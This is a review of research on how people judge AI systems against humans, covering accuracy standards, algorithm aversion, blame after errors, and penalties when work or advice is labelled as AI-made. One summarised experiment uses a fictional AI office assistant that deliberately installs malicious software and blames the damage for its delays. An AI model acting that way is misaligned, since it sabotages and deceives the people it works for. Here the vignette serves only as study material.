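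Regulators also have to decide how accurate an AI must be. The European Union's AI Act requires some AI systems to be accurate enough for their purpose, and *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) argues that this requires choosing a threshold. The threshold could be the average human's performance or the best human's, and an AI might do better than humans on one measure and worse on another. Requiring an AI to be "as good as a human" could therefore set a strict standard or a lenient one.

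### Self-driving cars

Driving is hardly expert work, but researchers have measured the risks people accept more carefully for driving than for anything else. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China. Some judged the risks of human-driven cars and others those of self-driving cars. Each person saw a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and said whether they could accept each one.

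Fewer people accepted higher death rates. Liu's team plotted this relationship for self-driving and human-driven cars, then compared the two death rates at a given level of acceptance. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars to be equally acceptable.

Liu, Wang and Vincent found a similar ratio in South Korea in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*. Half of the Korean respondents accepted 10 deaths a year per million people from human drivers, and 2.2 from self-driving cars. The actual rate of traffic deaths was about 85 per million, roughly eight times the limit they stated for human drivers. In China, the actual rate was about 90 times the stated limit. People put up with far more risk on the road than they say they would accept. The ratio between the two limits is therefore more informative than either limit, since both groups answered the same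 kind of question.

To find the reason, the Korean and Chinese teams ran two further studies in which participants read that a self-driving car was exactly as safe as the average human driver. Participants still accepted the car's risks less readily than the driver's, and lower trust explained this better than fear did. Some may not have believed that the car was that safe.

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, proposed that people demand very safe self-driving cars partly because of how they see their own driving. In a representative sample of Americans, the median estimate was that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as the respondent did. Only 11% said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver.

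Suppose that the average driver has 100 crashes over some very long distance, and that a woman who gives the median answer believes she would have 34. A car 10% safer than average would have 90, so she would think she was 2.6 times as likely to crash in it as when driving herself. The car would have to be about three times as safe as the average driver just to match her estimate of her own driving. If she demands a car four to five times as safe, she is asking for 20 to 25 crashes, which is far fewer than the average driver's 100 but only modestly fewer than her own 34.

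Her reasoning is consistent, but not everyone who reasons this way can have the facts right. Most drivers can be safer than average if a few terrible drivers cause most of the crashes, but that can't explain a mean answer of 63%. If everyone in the sample were right about themselves and drove the same distance, their average would be 37 crashes, not 100. The scale was part of the problem, because it didn't let people say they were worse than average. A second survey therefore asked people to rank themselves against other drivers, and the median person claimed to be safer than 76% of them, although only half of drivers can be in the top half.

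This overconfidence leads people to demand more safety from any driver, including a human taxi driver, so it does not by itself produce a double standard. To separate overconfidence from a double standard, Shariff and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,925 online participants. Some named the lowest safety ranking they would accept in a self-driving car, and the others named the lowest they would accept in a human driver. On average, participants required the self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and the human to be safer than 68%.

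The team had also told half of the participants that most people overrate themselves. This lowered their ranking of their own driving from 73 to 61. They then demanded less of human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars did not clearly change. Overrating their own driving may help explain why people demand so much of drivers in general. The experiment did not identify what else keeps their demands on self-driving cars high.

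A few people were instead more lenient toward self-driving cars than toward human drivers. In the second survey, 19 respondents would have ridden in a self-driving car ranked at the very bottom for safety, but only one would have ridden with a human driver that bad. All these answers are about imaginary cars, and most respondents had never been in a real robotaxi. The answers also show what passengers want, not whether waiting for such safe cars would lead to more deaths.

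### Large errors, near misses and odd mistakes

People do not seem to weigh mistakes in proportion to their size. *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) reports nine studies, with 4,820 participants, on how people choose between forecasters. It found diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning that the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the difference between one that is off by 10 and one that is off by 12.

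This can make a worse forecaster more attractive. Suppose that the annoyance a bad forecast causes grows with the square root of its error. An algorithm that is always off by 4 causes an annoyance of 2 every time. A human who is exactly right half the time and off by 9 the other half causes 0 or 3, which averages 1.5. The human's average error is 4.5, so the algorithm is more accurate, yet the human is less annoying. (The square root is only an illustration.)

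In the experiments, people paid extra for a forecasting model that was more likely to be perfect, even when its average performance was no better. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes another experiment in which participants chose between their own predictions and those of an algorithm that followed the best possible strategy. As the task became less predictable, more of them chose their own predictions. Many knew the algorithm was better on average but thought they had a better chance of getting the answer exactly right.

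This explanation works for forecasts that can be slightly or badly wrong, but it is less useful for a yes-or-no reading of an X-ray, where the chance of a perfect answer is the same as the accuracy rate.

Dietvorst has also found that people judge an algorithm against a target when they should compare it with the human alternative. According to Chicago Booth, participants who had learned that the algorithm usually missed their performance goal kept their own forecasts, even when they believed the algorithm would do better. Surveys that ask for an acceptable error rate encourage the same mistake. A Copenhagen employee who rejected an AI with an 8% error rate because it exceeded a limit of 6.8% might end up with a human reader who errs 12% of the time.

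How people rate an AI also depends on which mistakes it makes. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, showed 33 people sequences of images taken near railway tracks, highlighting the people an AI had supposedly detected. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI 95 on average when it found everyone, 66 when it missed someone who was hard to see, and 54 when it missed someone in plain sight.

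The ratings depended most on where the missed person stood. The AI scored 82 when it missed a hard-to-see person far away and clear of the tracks, but 36 when that person was on the tracks close to the train. Participants rated the AI lower when the missed person was in more danger, even though Müller had told them that its only task was to detect people and that it could not judge danger.

Her study had no human comparison, so it does not show whether people would have judged a human lookout more gently. But it suggests that a program and a person with equal error rates could get different ratings if the program's mistakes looked stranger or more dangerous. Lenskjold and colleagues in Copenhagen raised this possibility but did not resolve it.

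How many mistakes people accept also depends on the stakes of the task. In *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life*, Besanson and Todeschini (2026) found that 24% of 170 respondents called accuracy extremely important in the AI tools they use at work, compared with 9% for the tools they use in their personal lives. In law, a rate of invented citations that might be tolerable in an exploratory research memo would not be tolerable in a court brief (*From Process to Evidence*, 2026).

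Sometimes nobody can check the work quickly. US public defenders represent people who cannot afford a lawyer, and they may have a dozen video streams to review where there used to be one. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) describes their low tolerance for errors, since an AI that misses decisive footage could make a client lose the case. But tired people miss things too, and watching all the footage to check the AI would take up the time it was meant to save.

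Lawyers also have little evidence on how often their colleagues are wrong, which they would need to set a comparable limit. One exception is an exercise in which 61 US federal judges decided which state's law applied to a car accident. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, later gave it to OpenAI's GPT-5, which made no errors, while some of the judges did. The experiment's design determined which answers were correct and varied whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic. A lawyer who thinks judges should sometimes bend a rule for a sympathetic party might not count all of the judges' departures from the rule as mistakes.

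## How do trust and blame change after a mistake?

The limits in the last section concern how many mistakes people would accept in the long run, but people usually encounter mistakes one at a time. After a mistake, they often lose more trust in a machine than in a person, yet they often blame the machine less. A patient who learns that a radiologist or a program missed a tumour, for example, has to decide both whether to go back and whom to hold responsible.

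### Betting on a model after watching it err

In the 2015 experiments that gave algorithm aversion its name, Dietvorst and colleagues let people watch a statistical model make mistakes and then asked them to bet money on it. In the first experiment, 361 people played the part of a university admissions officer. They had to forecast how well real business students had done, as a percentile among their classmates, from eight facts such as test scores and interview quality. They read that the admissions office had built a model to make the same forecasts from the same facts. The experiment then went as follows:

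1. The team divided participants at random into four groups. One group made forecasts for 15 applicants and saw after each one how the student had really done. Another saw the model's forecasts for 15 applicants alongside the true results. A third made forecasts and saw the model's as well. The fourth group skipped this stage.
2. Everyone learned that they would now make ten forecasts for money, with $1 for each one that came within five percentiles of the truth.
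3. Before starting, they chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would set their pay for all ten.

People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Seeing their own mistakes did not make people significantly less likely to bet on themselves, although those mistakes were larger. Participants' paid forecasts were off by 26.6 percentiles on average and the model's by 22.1, so betting on the model would have earned them $1.78 instead of $1.38. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who had not seen the model forecast rated their confidence in it at about 3.1, and people who had seen it forecast rated it at about 2.6. Their confidence in their own forecasts stayed between 2.5 and 2.7 whatever they had seen.

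The team repeated the experiment with a different task, ranking US states by number of airline passengers, where the model's errors were about half as large as the participants'. They also ran a version in which the alternative to the model was another participant. In all four experiments that varied what people saw, seeing the model forecast made them less likely to bet on it. Across all five experiments, 741 people saw both the model and the human forecast, and 83% of them saw the model do better. Even those 83% bet on the model less often than people who had never seen it forecast, a difference that was statistically reliable in three of the four experiments.

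Some loss of confidence was reasonable, because people had expected too much at first. In the largest experiment, 1,036 online participants who were ranking states were asked how well they thought they and the model would do.

| | Average error of the model (in ranks) | Average error of the participant (in ranks) | States the model gets exactly right (out of 50) | States the participant gets exactly right (out of 50) |
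|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate by people who had seen neither | 5.1 | 8.1 | 30.4 | 16.7 |
| Estimate by people who had seen both | 6.5 | 8.3 | 15.8 | 8.6 |
| Actual | 4.4 | 8.3 | 6.0 | 2.2 |

People who had seen neither forecaster expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, five times the true number. Those who had watched it expected 16, which was still too many but closer. On this measure, losing confidence was a correction. But they also thought the model's typical error was 6.5 ranks when it was 4.4, a worse estimate than that of people who had seen nothing, while they judged their own error almost perfectly. (They answered these questions after placing their bets, so some may have adjusted their answers to fit their choice.)

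Participants still thought the model was more accurate than they were. Among those who expected the model to be exactly right more often than they would be, 63% bet on it if they had not seen its forecasts and 55% if they had. When people reported equal confidence in the model and the human, most bet on the human, which comes close to a double standard. But people may enjoy making their own forecasts, which would explain part of this preference without a double standard. Participants did bet on the model more often when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts than when it was their own, though the two groups took part in separate experiments.

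*To err is human, not algorithmic* (Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova, 2021) describes a cleaner test by Prahl and Van Swol (2017), in which the person and the machine made the same mistake. Over 14 rounds, participants forecast quantities such as the average length of an operation, with advice from either a computer or a person. The advice was good until the sixth round, when everyone received the same bad advice. Those who thought it came from a computer then reduced their use of the advice more than those who thought it came from a person.

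Participants in the 2015 experiments had to bet entirely on the model or not at all, which may have made it less attractive. A follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020), found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Expert work often allows this, as when a doctor adjusts what a program suggests. The 2015 results therefore apply best where people must either accept a machine's answer or do without it.

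### What one mistake implies about the next

Observers can infer more about an expert's general ability from some mistakes than from others. If a mathematician gets a school-level sum wrong, most people will doubt the rest of the work, since anyone who can do hard mathematics can normally do easy mathematics. This inference works for human experts because humans mostly find the same tasks hard. It works less well for AI, which may fail at a task a child can do and succeed at one most adults can't.

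In laboratory experiments described in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), people assumed that what is hard for humans is also hard for AI. They therefore concluded too much from an AI's failure at a task that humans find easy and from its success at a task that humans find difficult. The first error could lead someone to give up a system that is good overall, and the second to rely on a poor one. So people can lose more trust in an AI than they should after an odd mistake, even if they have no dislike of machines and are simply applying a rule that works for people.

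People also react to a single mistake when it harms somebody else. Renier's team had 709 people read about a man whom either an employee or an algorithm had wrongly turned down for a job or a mortgage. On a 5-point scale, participants rated the mistake less acceptable when an algorithm had made it (2.59 against 2.81) and reported slightly stronger negative feelings (3.21 against 3.04). They agreed more strongly that the company should improve the algorithm than that it should train the employee (4.64 against 4.17).

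The largest gap was between agreement that the company should stop using the algorithm, which averaged 3.38, and agreement that it should fire the employee, which averaged 2.44. These questions are hard to compare, because firing takes away someone's livelihood and switching off a program does not. Some participants in the algorithm group read that such algorithms usually do better than humans, and others read that they do equally well, but this made no difference to how acceptable they found the mistake. A good record apparently did not make people much more tolerant of the algorithm, at least when they read about the record in a sentence and about the victim in a story.

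### When one failure counts against other systems

In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled residents would receive. It cut the allowance of Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32 without explanation. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) showed people a news article about this case that attributed the decision to either an algorithm or a person. They asked how likely it was that an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky would get the calculations wrong.

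People expected more mistakes from the Kentucky algorithm than from the Kentucky employee, with average ratings of 5.32 and 4.84 on a 7-point scale (*d* = 0.36). The same pattern appeared in a sample matched to the US population and in a sample of people who worked or had trained in technology. It also appeared when everyone read beforehand that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations are wrong on average. The team ran 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants in total.

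Their explanation is that people see algorithms as more alike than human employees. Participants rated the similarity of algorithms doing such work at 5.60 out of 7 and that of employees at 4.46, and this difference statistically accounted for the gap. Scores on a test of AI knowledge did not predict who generalized more. In another study, some participants read that states hire different contractors, so the algorithms have little in common. They expected about as many mistakes from the second algorithm (4.64) as others did from the second employee (4.45). Without that information, the figures were 5.28 for the algorithm and 4.39 for the employee.

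This result counts against the explanation that people generally dislike machines, because one sentence about contractors should not remove a general dislike. It also counts against the idea that people expect machines to be perfect and react badly when they are not. People were acting on a belief about how similar the systems were, and they revised it when they learned more. Whether systems really are similar depends on the case. Longoni and colleagues think they usually are not in US government, where agencies buy from different firms or build their own. But if two hospitals run the same program, a failure at one is strong evidence about the other.

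Distrust of one algorithm can spread to others and make people less willing to apply for benefits. Parents who read that an algorithm had miscalculated a cash benefit for poor families in Michigan said they would be less likely to apply for that benefit in their own state if it used an algorithm, compared with parents who read about the same mistake by an employee (*d* = 0.55). Distrust did not spread when a person was in charge. After reading about a failed algorithm in Michigan, people expected no more errors from an algorithm in Ohio that assisted a human official than others expected from an official working alone.

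One assistant's misconduct can lower people's opinion of others of its kind, as incompetence can. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025; first released in 2024) reports two experiments in which participants read about an office assistant, either an AI or a human. In some versions, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software and used the damage as an excuse for falling behind. In the others, the assistant installed ordinary software in the normal way. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely the assistant, and others of its kind, were to behave immorally.

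In the first experiment, with 720 people, the assistant had no name and the wider group was either chatbot assistants or human personal assistants. Misconduct made both groups look worse, by similar amounts. In the second, with 684 people, the assistant was called Ezal, and the wider groups were AIs and humans in general. The rating of AIs in general rose from 2.51 to 3.61 when Ezal was an AI, while the rating of humans in general rose only from 4.05 to 4.15 when Ezal was a human.

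Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, but even after an AI's misconduct, participants thought AIs in general were less likely to behave immorally than humans in general. Participants already had a poor opinion of humans, so one more employee's misconduct gave them no new information. Most people have known thousands of humans and few AIs, so a single case should change their view of AIs more. The researchers similarly suggest that people lack settled expectations of AI and tend to see all AIs as one kind of thing.

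People also did not judge the offending AI itself more harshly than the offending human. In the second experiment, they rated the human 5.58 and the AI 5.17. The paper says that participants in the first experiment judged the AI more harshly, but the averages it reports, 4.53 for the chatbot and 5.30 for the human, suggest the opposite.

### Teachers who let an AI's mistake stand

All these participants knew a mistake had happened. At work, an expert who checks a machine's output has to notice the mistake first, and can miss it by trusting the machine too much.

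Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave more than 1,300 teachers in Greece a piece of student work in their own subject with a deliberately wrong score. Half read that a colleague had given the score and half that an AI had, and the teachers then set a final grade. According to Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, the score was always 5 out of 10, and a checklist showed which parts of the answer were correct. Some teachers saw work that deserved an 8, so the score was too harsh, and others saw work that deserved a 2, so it was too lenient.

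The researchers measured the fairness gap, the distance between the teacher's final grade and the right one. If the right grade is 8, a teacher who leaves a harsh score at 5 has a gap of 3, and one who raises it to 7 has a gap of 1. When the score was too harsh, the gap was 22% larger if the teacher thought an AI, rather than a colleague, had given it. For instance, if teachers left an average of 1 point uncorrected after a colleague's harsh score, they would leave 1.22 points after an AI's. When the score was too lenient, it made no statistically reliable difference whether teachers thought it came from an AI or a colleague. The extra deference to AI therefore appeared only when scores were too low, so it hurt students who deserved higher grades.

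Teachers' opinions of AI did not predict this. According to Dolan, teachers rated AI as less fair, less competent and less accountable than a colleague, and most did not want to use it for grading. But in the harsh condition they saw the AI as able and responsible, and these ratings statistically explained more than half of the effect. Megalokonomou said in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people take strictness in an AI as a sign of competence but do not give a lenient AI the same credit. Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology deferred most to the harsh AI.

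The checklist made the right grade easy to work out, and each teacher graded only one piece of work. Real grading is vaguer and more hurried, which could make teachers lean on the AI more or trust their own judgment more. Still, the experiment limits what we can conclude from the 2015 bets. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people the true result after every forecast, so the model's errors were obvious, but nobody told the Greek teachers that the score was wrong. People may punish a machine for mistakes they know about and still miss mistakes they would have caught in a colleague's work.

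### Who gets the blame

In Renier's experiment, participants found the algorithm's mistake less acceptable than the employee's but blamed the algorithm less for it. Blame averaged 3.38 for the algorithm and 3.81 for the employee, a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations. Participants also held the algorithm less accountable (3.23 against 3.85), but they forgave it less (2.47 against 2.75).

Blame becomes harder to assign when a person and a machine share a task. In May 2016, a Tesla driving on Autopilot hit a tractor-trailer, killing the man in the driver's seat. Neither he nor the software had braked. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, note that press coverage focused on the man and on a rumour that he had been watching a Harry Potter film, for which there turned out to be no evidence.

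To see whether this was typical, the team asked people to judge invented crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. The main driver steered and the second could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second swerved into the pedestrian. People blamed the second driver for these crashes, and gave humans and machines about the same amount of blame. In other stories, both drivers made a mistake, because the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second failed to step in. The table shows average ratings of blame and responsibility from one study of these double mistakes. Higher numbers mean more blame, and the machine's figure includes blame for the company that made the car.

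| Who was driving | Blame for the machine | Blame for the human |
|---|---|---|
| Machine, with a human as backup | 59.5 | 70.2 |
| Human, with a machine as backup | 48.5 | 72.8 |
| Machine alone | 75.6 | n/a |

(The figures for human drivers are derived from the coefficients of the team's statistical model.) The machine received much less blame for the same mistake when it shared the driving with a human than when it drove alone. Sharing with another machine did not reduce its blame in the same way. In a separate study, average blame was 57 for a machine with a human backup and 68 for one with a machine backup. Participants thought the human and the machine were equally competent, so a low opinion of the machine cannot explain the difference. The effect disappeared in a third study, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

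People can blame someone who had no real chance to prevent the harm. In research at Delft University of Technology, reported in IO+'s *Drivers of automated vehicles are blamed for crashes they cannot reasonably avoid*, people gave the driver of a partly automated car most of the blame for such crashes. The same could happen to a doctor who nominally supervises a program but has only seconds to check each result.

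Not every study finds that people blame machines less than humans. Manoli and colleagues cite an experiment by Hong in which 248 people read about accidents with one driver and blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver. Blame may depend heavily on whether there is a person to blame and on the type of wrong.

People seem to react less strongly to discrimination by a machine than by a person. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2023) had participants read about hiring decisions that disadvantaged women, with the same outcome whether an algorithm or a person had made them. Participants were less outraged when the algorithm had decided, largely because they did not think an algorithm could be prejudiced. They were also less inclined to hold the company legally liable.

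Hidalgo and colleagues (2021) looked for a general rule in their book *How Humans Judge Machines*, which covers dozens of scenarios. Each participant read about an action by either a human or a machine. Roughly, people judged humans by their intentions and machines by the outcome. Participants gave humans who caused harm by accident credit for meaning well but gave machines no such credit, so they rated machines worse in accidents. Where the harm looked intentional or unfair, they were harder on the human. This fits Bigman's finding and may explain some of the conflict between studies of car crashes. Participants rated several things, including how harmful and how morally wrong the action was, so a poor rating for a machine did not measure blame alone.

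The same idea appears in marketing. *When Algorithms Fail* (2021), by Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, reports that customers react less negatively to a company when an algorithm causes harm than when an employee does. They argue that people see an algorithm as having less of a mind and therefore hold it less responsible. The difference shrinks when the algorithm seems more human. Based on this research, the American Marketing Association's *When Algorithms Go Bad* (2021) advises firms not to publicize human supervision of the algorithm after such a failure, even if human supervision would fix the problem. Customers were less negative about supervision by other technology.

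A human expert can also get more blame for a mistake when an AI was right. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked US adults to act as jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. More sided with the patient when an AI had flagged the abnormality and the radiologist had disagreed than when no AI was used. When the AI had also missed it, jurors were not reliably more lenient than when no AI was used. Telling jurors how often the AI was wrong could make them more lenient.

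That last result matters because jurors see only the cases that went to court. An AI that flags hundreds of harmless shadows will occasionally flag a real tumour that the radiologist dismissed, and the patient's lawyer will show the jury that case. Radiologists who expect to lose such cases have a reason to defer to the AI even when they think it is wrong, as the Greek teachers did for other reasons.

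### Less trust and less blame at once

Suppose a radiologist and an AI each miss the same tumour. Whether to trust either of them again depends on how likely they are to miss another. Blame is about the past mistake, and depends on whether the one who made it understood what was at stake, could have done better, and was careless or meant harm. People can therefore lose trust in a machine without blaming it, as drivers do when they replace faulty brakes.

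Both reactions can follow from a single belief, that a machine is a fixed mechanism without intentions. People who believe this should expect its mistake to recur, and so trust it much less, but they have nobody to blame. A human who errs may have been tired, and may feel bad enough to be more careful next time, so one mistake is weaker evidence that they will make another. But a human could also have tried harder, which makes the mistake blameworthy. The belief would also explain why participants in Renier's experiment neither blamed the algorithm much nor forgave it, since forgiving someone usually means giving up a grievance, and few people hold a grievance against a program.

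Some evidence supports the idea that people see machines as fixed. In Longoni's benefit studies, participants attributed an algorithm's decision to internal causes more than they did a person's, although this did not explain why distrust spread from one system to another. Longoni and colleagues also cite work by Berger and others (2021) in which seeing a mistake reduced reliance on an algorithm more than on a human, but not when the algorithm could learn. Dietvorst's participants consistently rated human forecasters as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice.

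They were wrong on that last point, at least about themselves, because the improvement they used to excuse their own mistakes barely happened. In one of the 2015 experiments, all 206 participants practised on 15 applicants and saw the true result each time. Their forecasts were off by an average of 29.1 percentiles during practice and 28.6 on the ten paid forecasts that followed. The model's average error was 22.6 in both stages.

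## Does the same work lose value when people learn that AI did it?

In the experiments on mistakes, people had a reason to think less of the machine. But most expert work contains no obvious mistake, and a patient who reads a page of sensible advice may have little to judge it by except who wrote it. Label experiments, which attribute the same work to either an AI or a human, can test how much authorship matters.

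### Medical advice under three labels

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed people four short exchanges between a patient and an online medical service, on topics such as quitting smoking and acid reflux. Some participants read that a doctor had written the replies, others that an AI had, and others that the two had worked together. Everyone saw the same text, which ChatGPT had drafted and a doctor had edited, so the joint label was accurate.

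In the first experiment, with 1,050 people, those who saw the AI label rated the advice less reliable (*d* = −0.28) and less empathetic (*d* = −0.27) than those who saw the doctor label, but just as easy to understand. A second experiment, with 1,230 people who matched the UK population, showed the same pattern. Participants were also less willing to follow the advice if they thought an AI was involved, with effects of −0.31 or stronger.

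People rated advice labeled as coming from both a doctor and AI no higher than advice labeled as coming from AI alone. This is surprising because in Longoni's experiments, people stopped resisting medical AI when it only supported a doctor who made the decision. The wording may explain the difference. Reis's second experiment described the doctor as revising a chatbot's text, which makes the chatbot sound like the author. Reis and colleagues cite another study in which people trusted the combination more once they were assured that humans would make the final decision.

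At the end of the second experiment, participants could save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the advice. About 19% did so in both the doctor group and the AI group, compared with 23% in the joint group, a difference that could be due to chance. Saving a link takes almost no effort, so this may reflect curiosity more than trust.

*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026) reports a similar but modest gap between advice from a nurse and advice from an AI. The advice's credibility depended more on whether it matched what people already expected than on who gave it.

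### Replies that make people feel heard

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, asked people to describe a difficult situation in their own lives. Some received a reply from another participant, and others received one from Microsoft's Bing Chat. The researchers independently varied whether they said the reply came from a human or an AI, so some people believed that a human had written an AI's reply, or the reverse.

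The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human ones did, with average ratings of 5.74 and 5.17 on a 7-point scale. Labelling a reply as AI made people feel less heard. The table shows the label's effect on four ratings. The averages come from *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean statistics course that reanalysed the team's data on 455 people, and the effect sizes are calculated from the averages and standard deviations given there.

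| Rating | Told "AI" | Told "human" | Effect of the AI label (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt heard | 5.13 | 5.81 | −0.49 |
| Reply captured what I said | 5.44 | 5.75 | −0.22 |
| Responder understood me | 5.09 | 5.80 | −0.47 |
| Felt connected to the responder | 3.94 | 4.88 | −0.56 |

Labelling a reply as AI-written reduced how heard people felt by about as much as the AI's better writing increased it. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025) points out that, as a result, accurately labelled AI and human replies made people feel equally heard. The human writers in Yin's experiment had no training in emotional support, so the experiment does not show how the AI would have compared with a counsellor.

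Most later studies have found the same effect. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI wrote every reply, but each was randomly labeled as human or AI. People rated replies with a human label as more empathetic, but less so the more they suspected that the supposed human had used AI to edit them.

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found a much smaller penalty for the AI label. In the first of two experiments, 641 people rated advice to a friend facing a possible break-up, written by GPT-4 or by people. They rated GPT-4's advice higher (*d* = 0.41) whatever the label. The AI label lowered quality ratings from 4.13 to 3.91 out of 5 for GPT-4's advice and from 3.64 to 3.52 for human advice. The label's effect was not statistically significant at the team's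 strict 1% threshold, though it would have been at the more common 5%. Unlike Yin's participants, who read about their own troubles, these participants judged advice to an imaginary friend.

### Poems and stories

Porter and Machery (2024) asked 1,634 people to distinguish poems by ten well-known poets, including Chaucer and Sylvia Plath, from poems that ChatGPT had written in their style. People were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and were more likely to think a human had written a poem if it was by ChatGPT.

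In a second experiment, 696 people rated ten poems, half of them by ChatGPT. One group was told that poets wrote all ten, another that AI did, and a third was told nothing about who wrote them. People rated the AI poems higher in overall quality (*d* = 0.67), but the group told that all the poems were by AI gave lower ratings than the group told that all were by poets (*d* = −0.51). Porter and Machery suggest that non-experts like the AI's simpler poems but expect AI to write badly, so when they enjoy a poem, they take that as a sign that a human wrote it.

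Over 90% of the people in the first experiment read poetry a few times a year at most. The computer scientist Ernest Davis criticized the AI poems in a reply, *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). If he is right, the readers' preference is weak evidence of the poems' quality. This criticism doesn't affect the finding about labels, because the poems were the same under every label.

The largest set of experiments on creative writing is in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026). Across 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 people, ratings fell when readers believed an AI had written a text or helped a person write it. The average drop was 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross, the business school where Berg works.

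In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) had 254 people read one of two very short stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025. The average rating was 4.72 out of 7 when the label named a human author, 4.52 when it named an AI and 4.37 when there was no label. The rating with the AI label was about 4% lower than with the human label, but none of the differences was statistically reliable, and the study was too small to detect effects of this size. The result is compatible with a small penalty for AI or with none.

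The table compares the effect of an AI label relative to a human one across these experiments. The last two rows are calculated from the averages the researchers reported.

| Work | Study | People | Effect of the AI label (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, overall quality | Porter and Machery | 696 | −0.51 |
| Replies to personal troubles, feeling heard | Yin and colleagues | 455 | −0.49 |
| Medical advice, reliability | Reis and colleagues | 1,050 | −0.28 |
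| Relationship advice, quality | Festor and colleagues | 641 | −0.23 for AI text, −0.10 for human text |
| Short stories, average of four ratings | Todasco and Cesare | 254 | −0.14 |

The two studies with the weakest effects are also the most recent, and they used newer models than the ChatGPT versions that wrote the poems and the medical advice. The tasks differed too, so it's unclear whether better AI has shrunk the penalty. Even the newer models were well behind the best ones available by late 2026.

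People may also miss or forget labels. Of the 300 people whom Todasco and Cesare recruited, 43 could not say afterwards who the stated author was, and Festor's team removed 288 of 931 for failing to recall their instructions. Excluding these people makes sense when studying how a belief about the author affects judgments. A label on a website will affect a smaller share of people than in these studies, because many visitors won't notice or remember it.

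### People who admit to using AI

In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that people trust someone less after that person discloses using AI. Their 13 experiments had more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Neither rewording the disclosure nor making it mandatory prevented the loss of trust. The loss was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

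Keeping quiet about using AI is also risky, since people lost even more trust in someone whose AI use came out later than in someone who disclosed it. This reaction is easier to defend than the penalty for disclosure, because hiding something is evidence about a person's honesty.

People also rate doctors lower for using AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,276 adults rated a doctor whose description either mentioned using AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment, or did not mention AI. Mentioning any of these uses lowered ratings of the doctor's competence, trustworthiness and empathy. Average willingness to book an appointment was 3.61 with no mention of AI, 3.32 with administrative AI and 3.16 with diagnostic AI. A patient might reasonably worry about a doctor using AI for diagnosis, but using it for paperwork is little indication of a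 doctor's medical skill.

Coworkers react similarly. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) found in experiments that people judged workers who use AI to be lazier and less competent than others. In a 2025 experiment by Haiyang Yang and colleagues, physicians thought that peers who relied on generative AI had weaker clinical skills.

### Workers who ignored good advice because someone was watching

If people expect this penalty, they may avoid AI even when it would improve their work. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested this in a real job. In July 2025 he hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work, to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories such as cat, clock and truck. The job went as follows:

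1. The worker chose a category for the image.
2. The worker saw the category that an AI had chosen, knowing that the AI was right 85% of the time.
3. If the two differed, the worker could keep the first answer or switch to the AI's.

A hiring specialist then scored the workers, and the firm invited about 30% of them back at double the pay. One group knew that the specialist would see only the accuracy of their final answers. The other group knew that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told everyone that the specialist had been instructed to pick the people likely to be most accurate at the same task, again with AI help.

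Workers whose switching was visible switched on 26.2% of images, compared with 30.5% for those whose switching was private. Their final accuracy was also lower, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%. They took about two seconds longer over their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and they were no better at choosing when to switch. Almog also told some workers that the specialist already knew about their good record on Upwork, but this made no difference.

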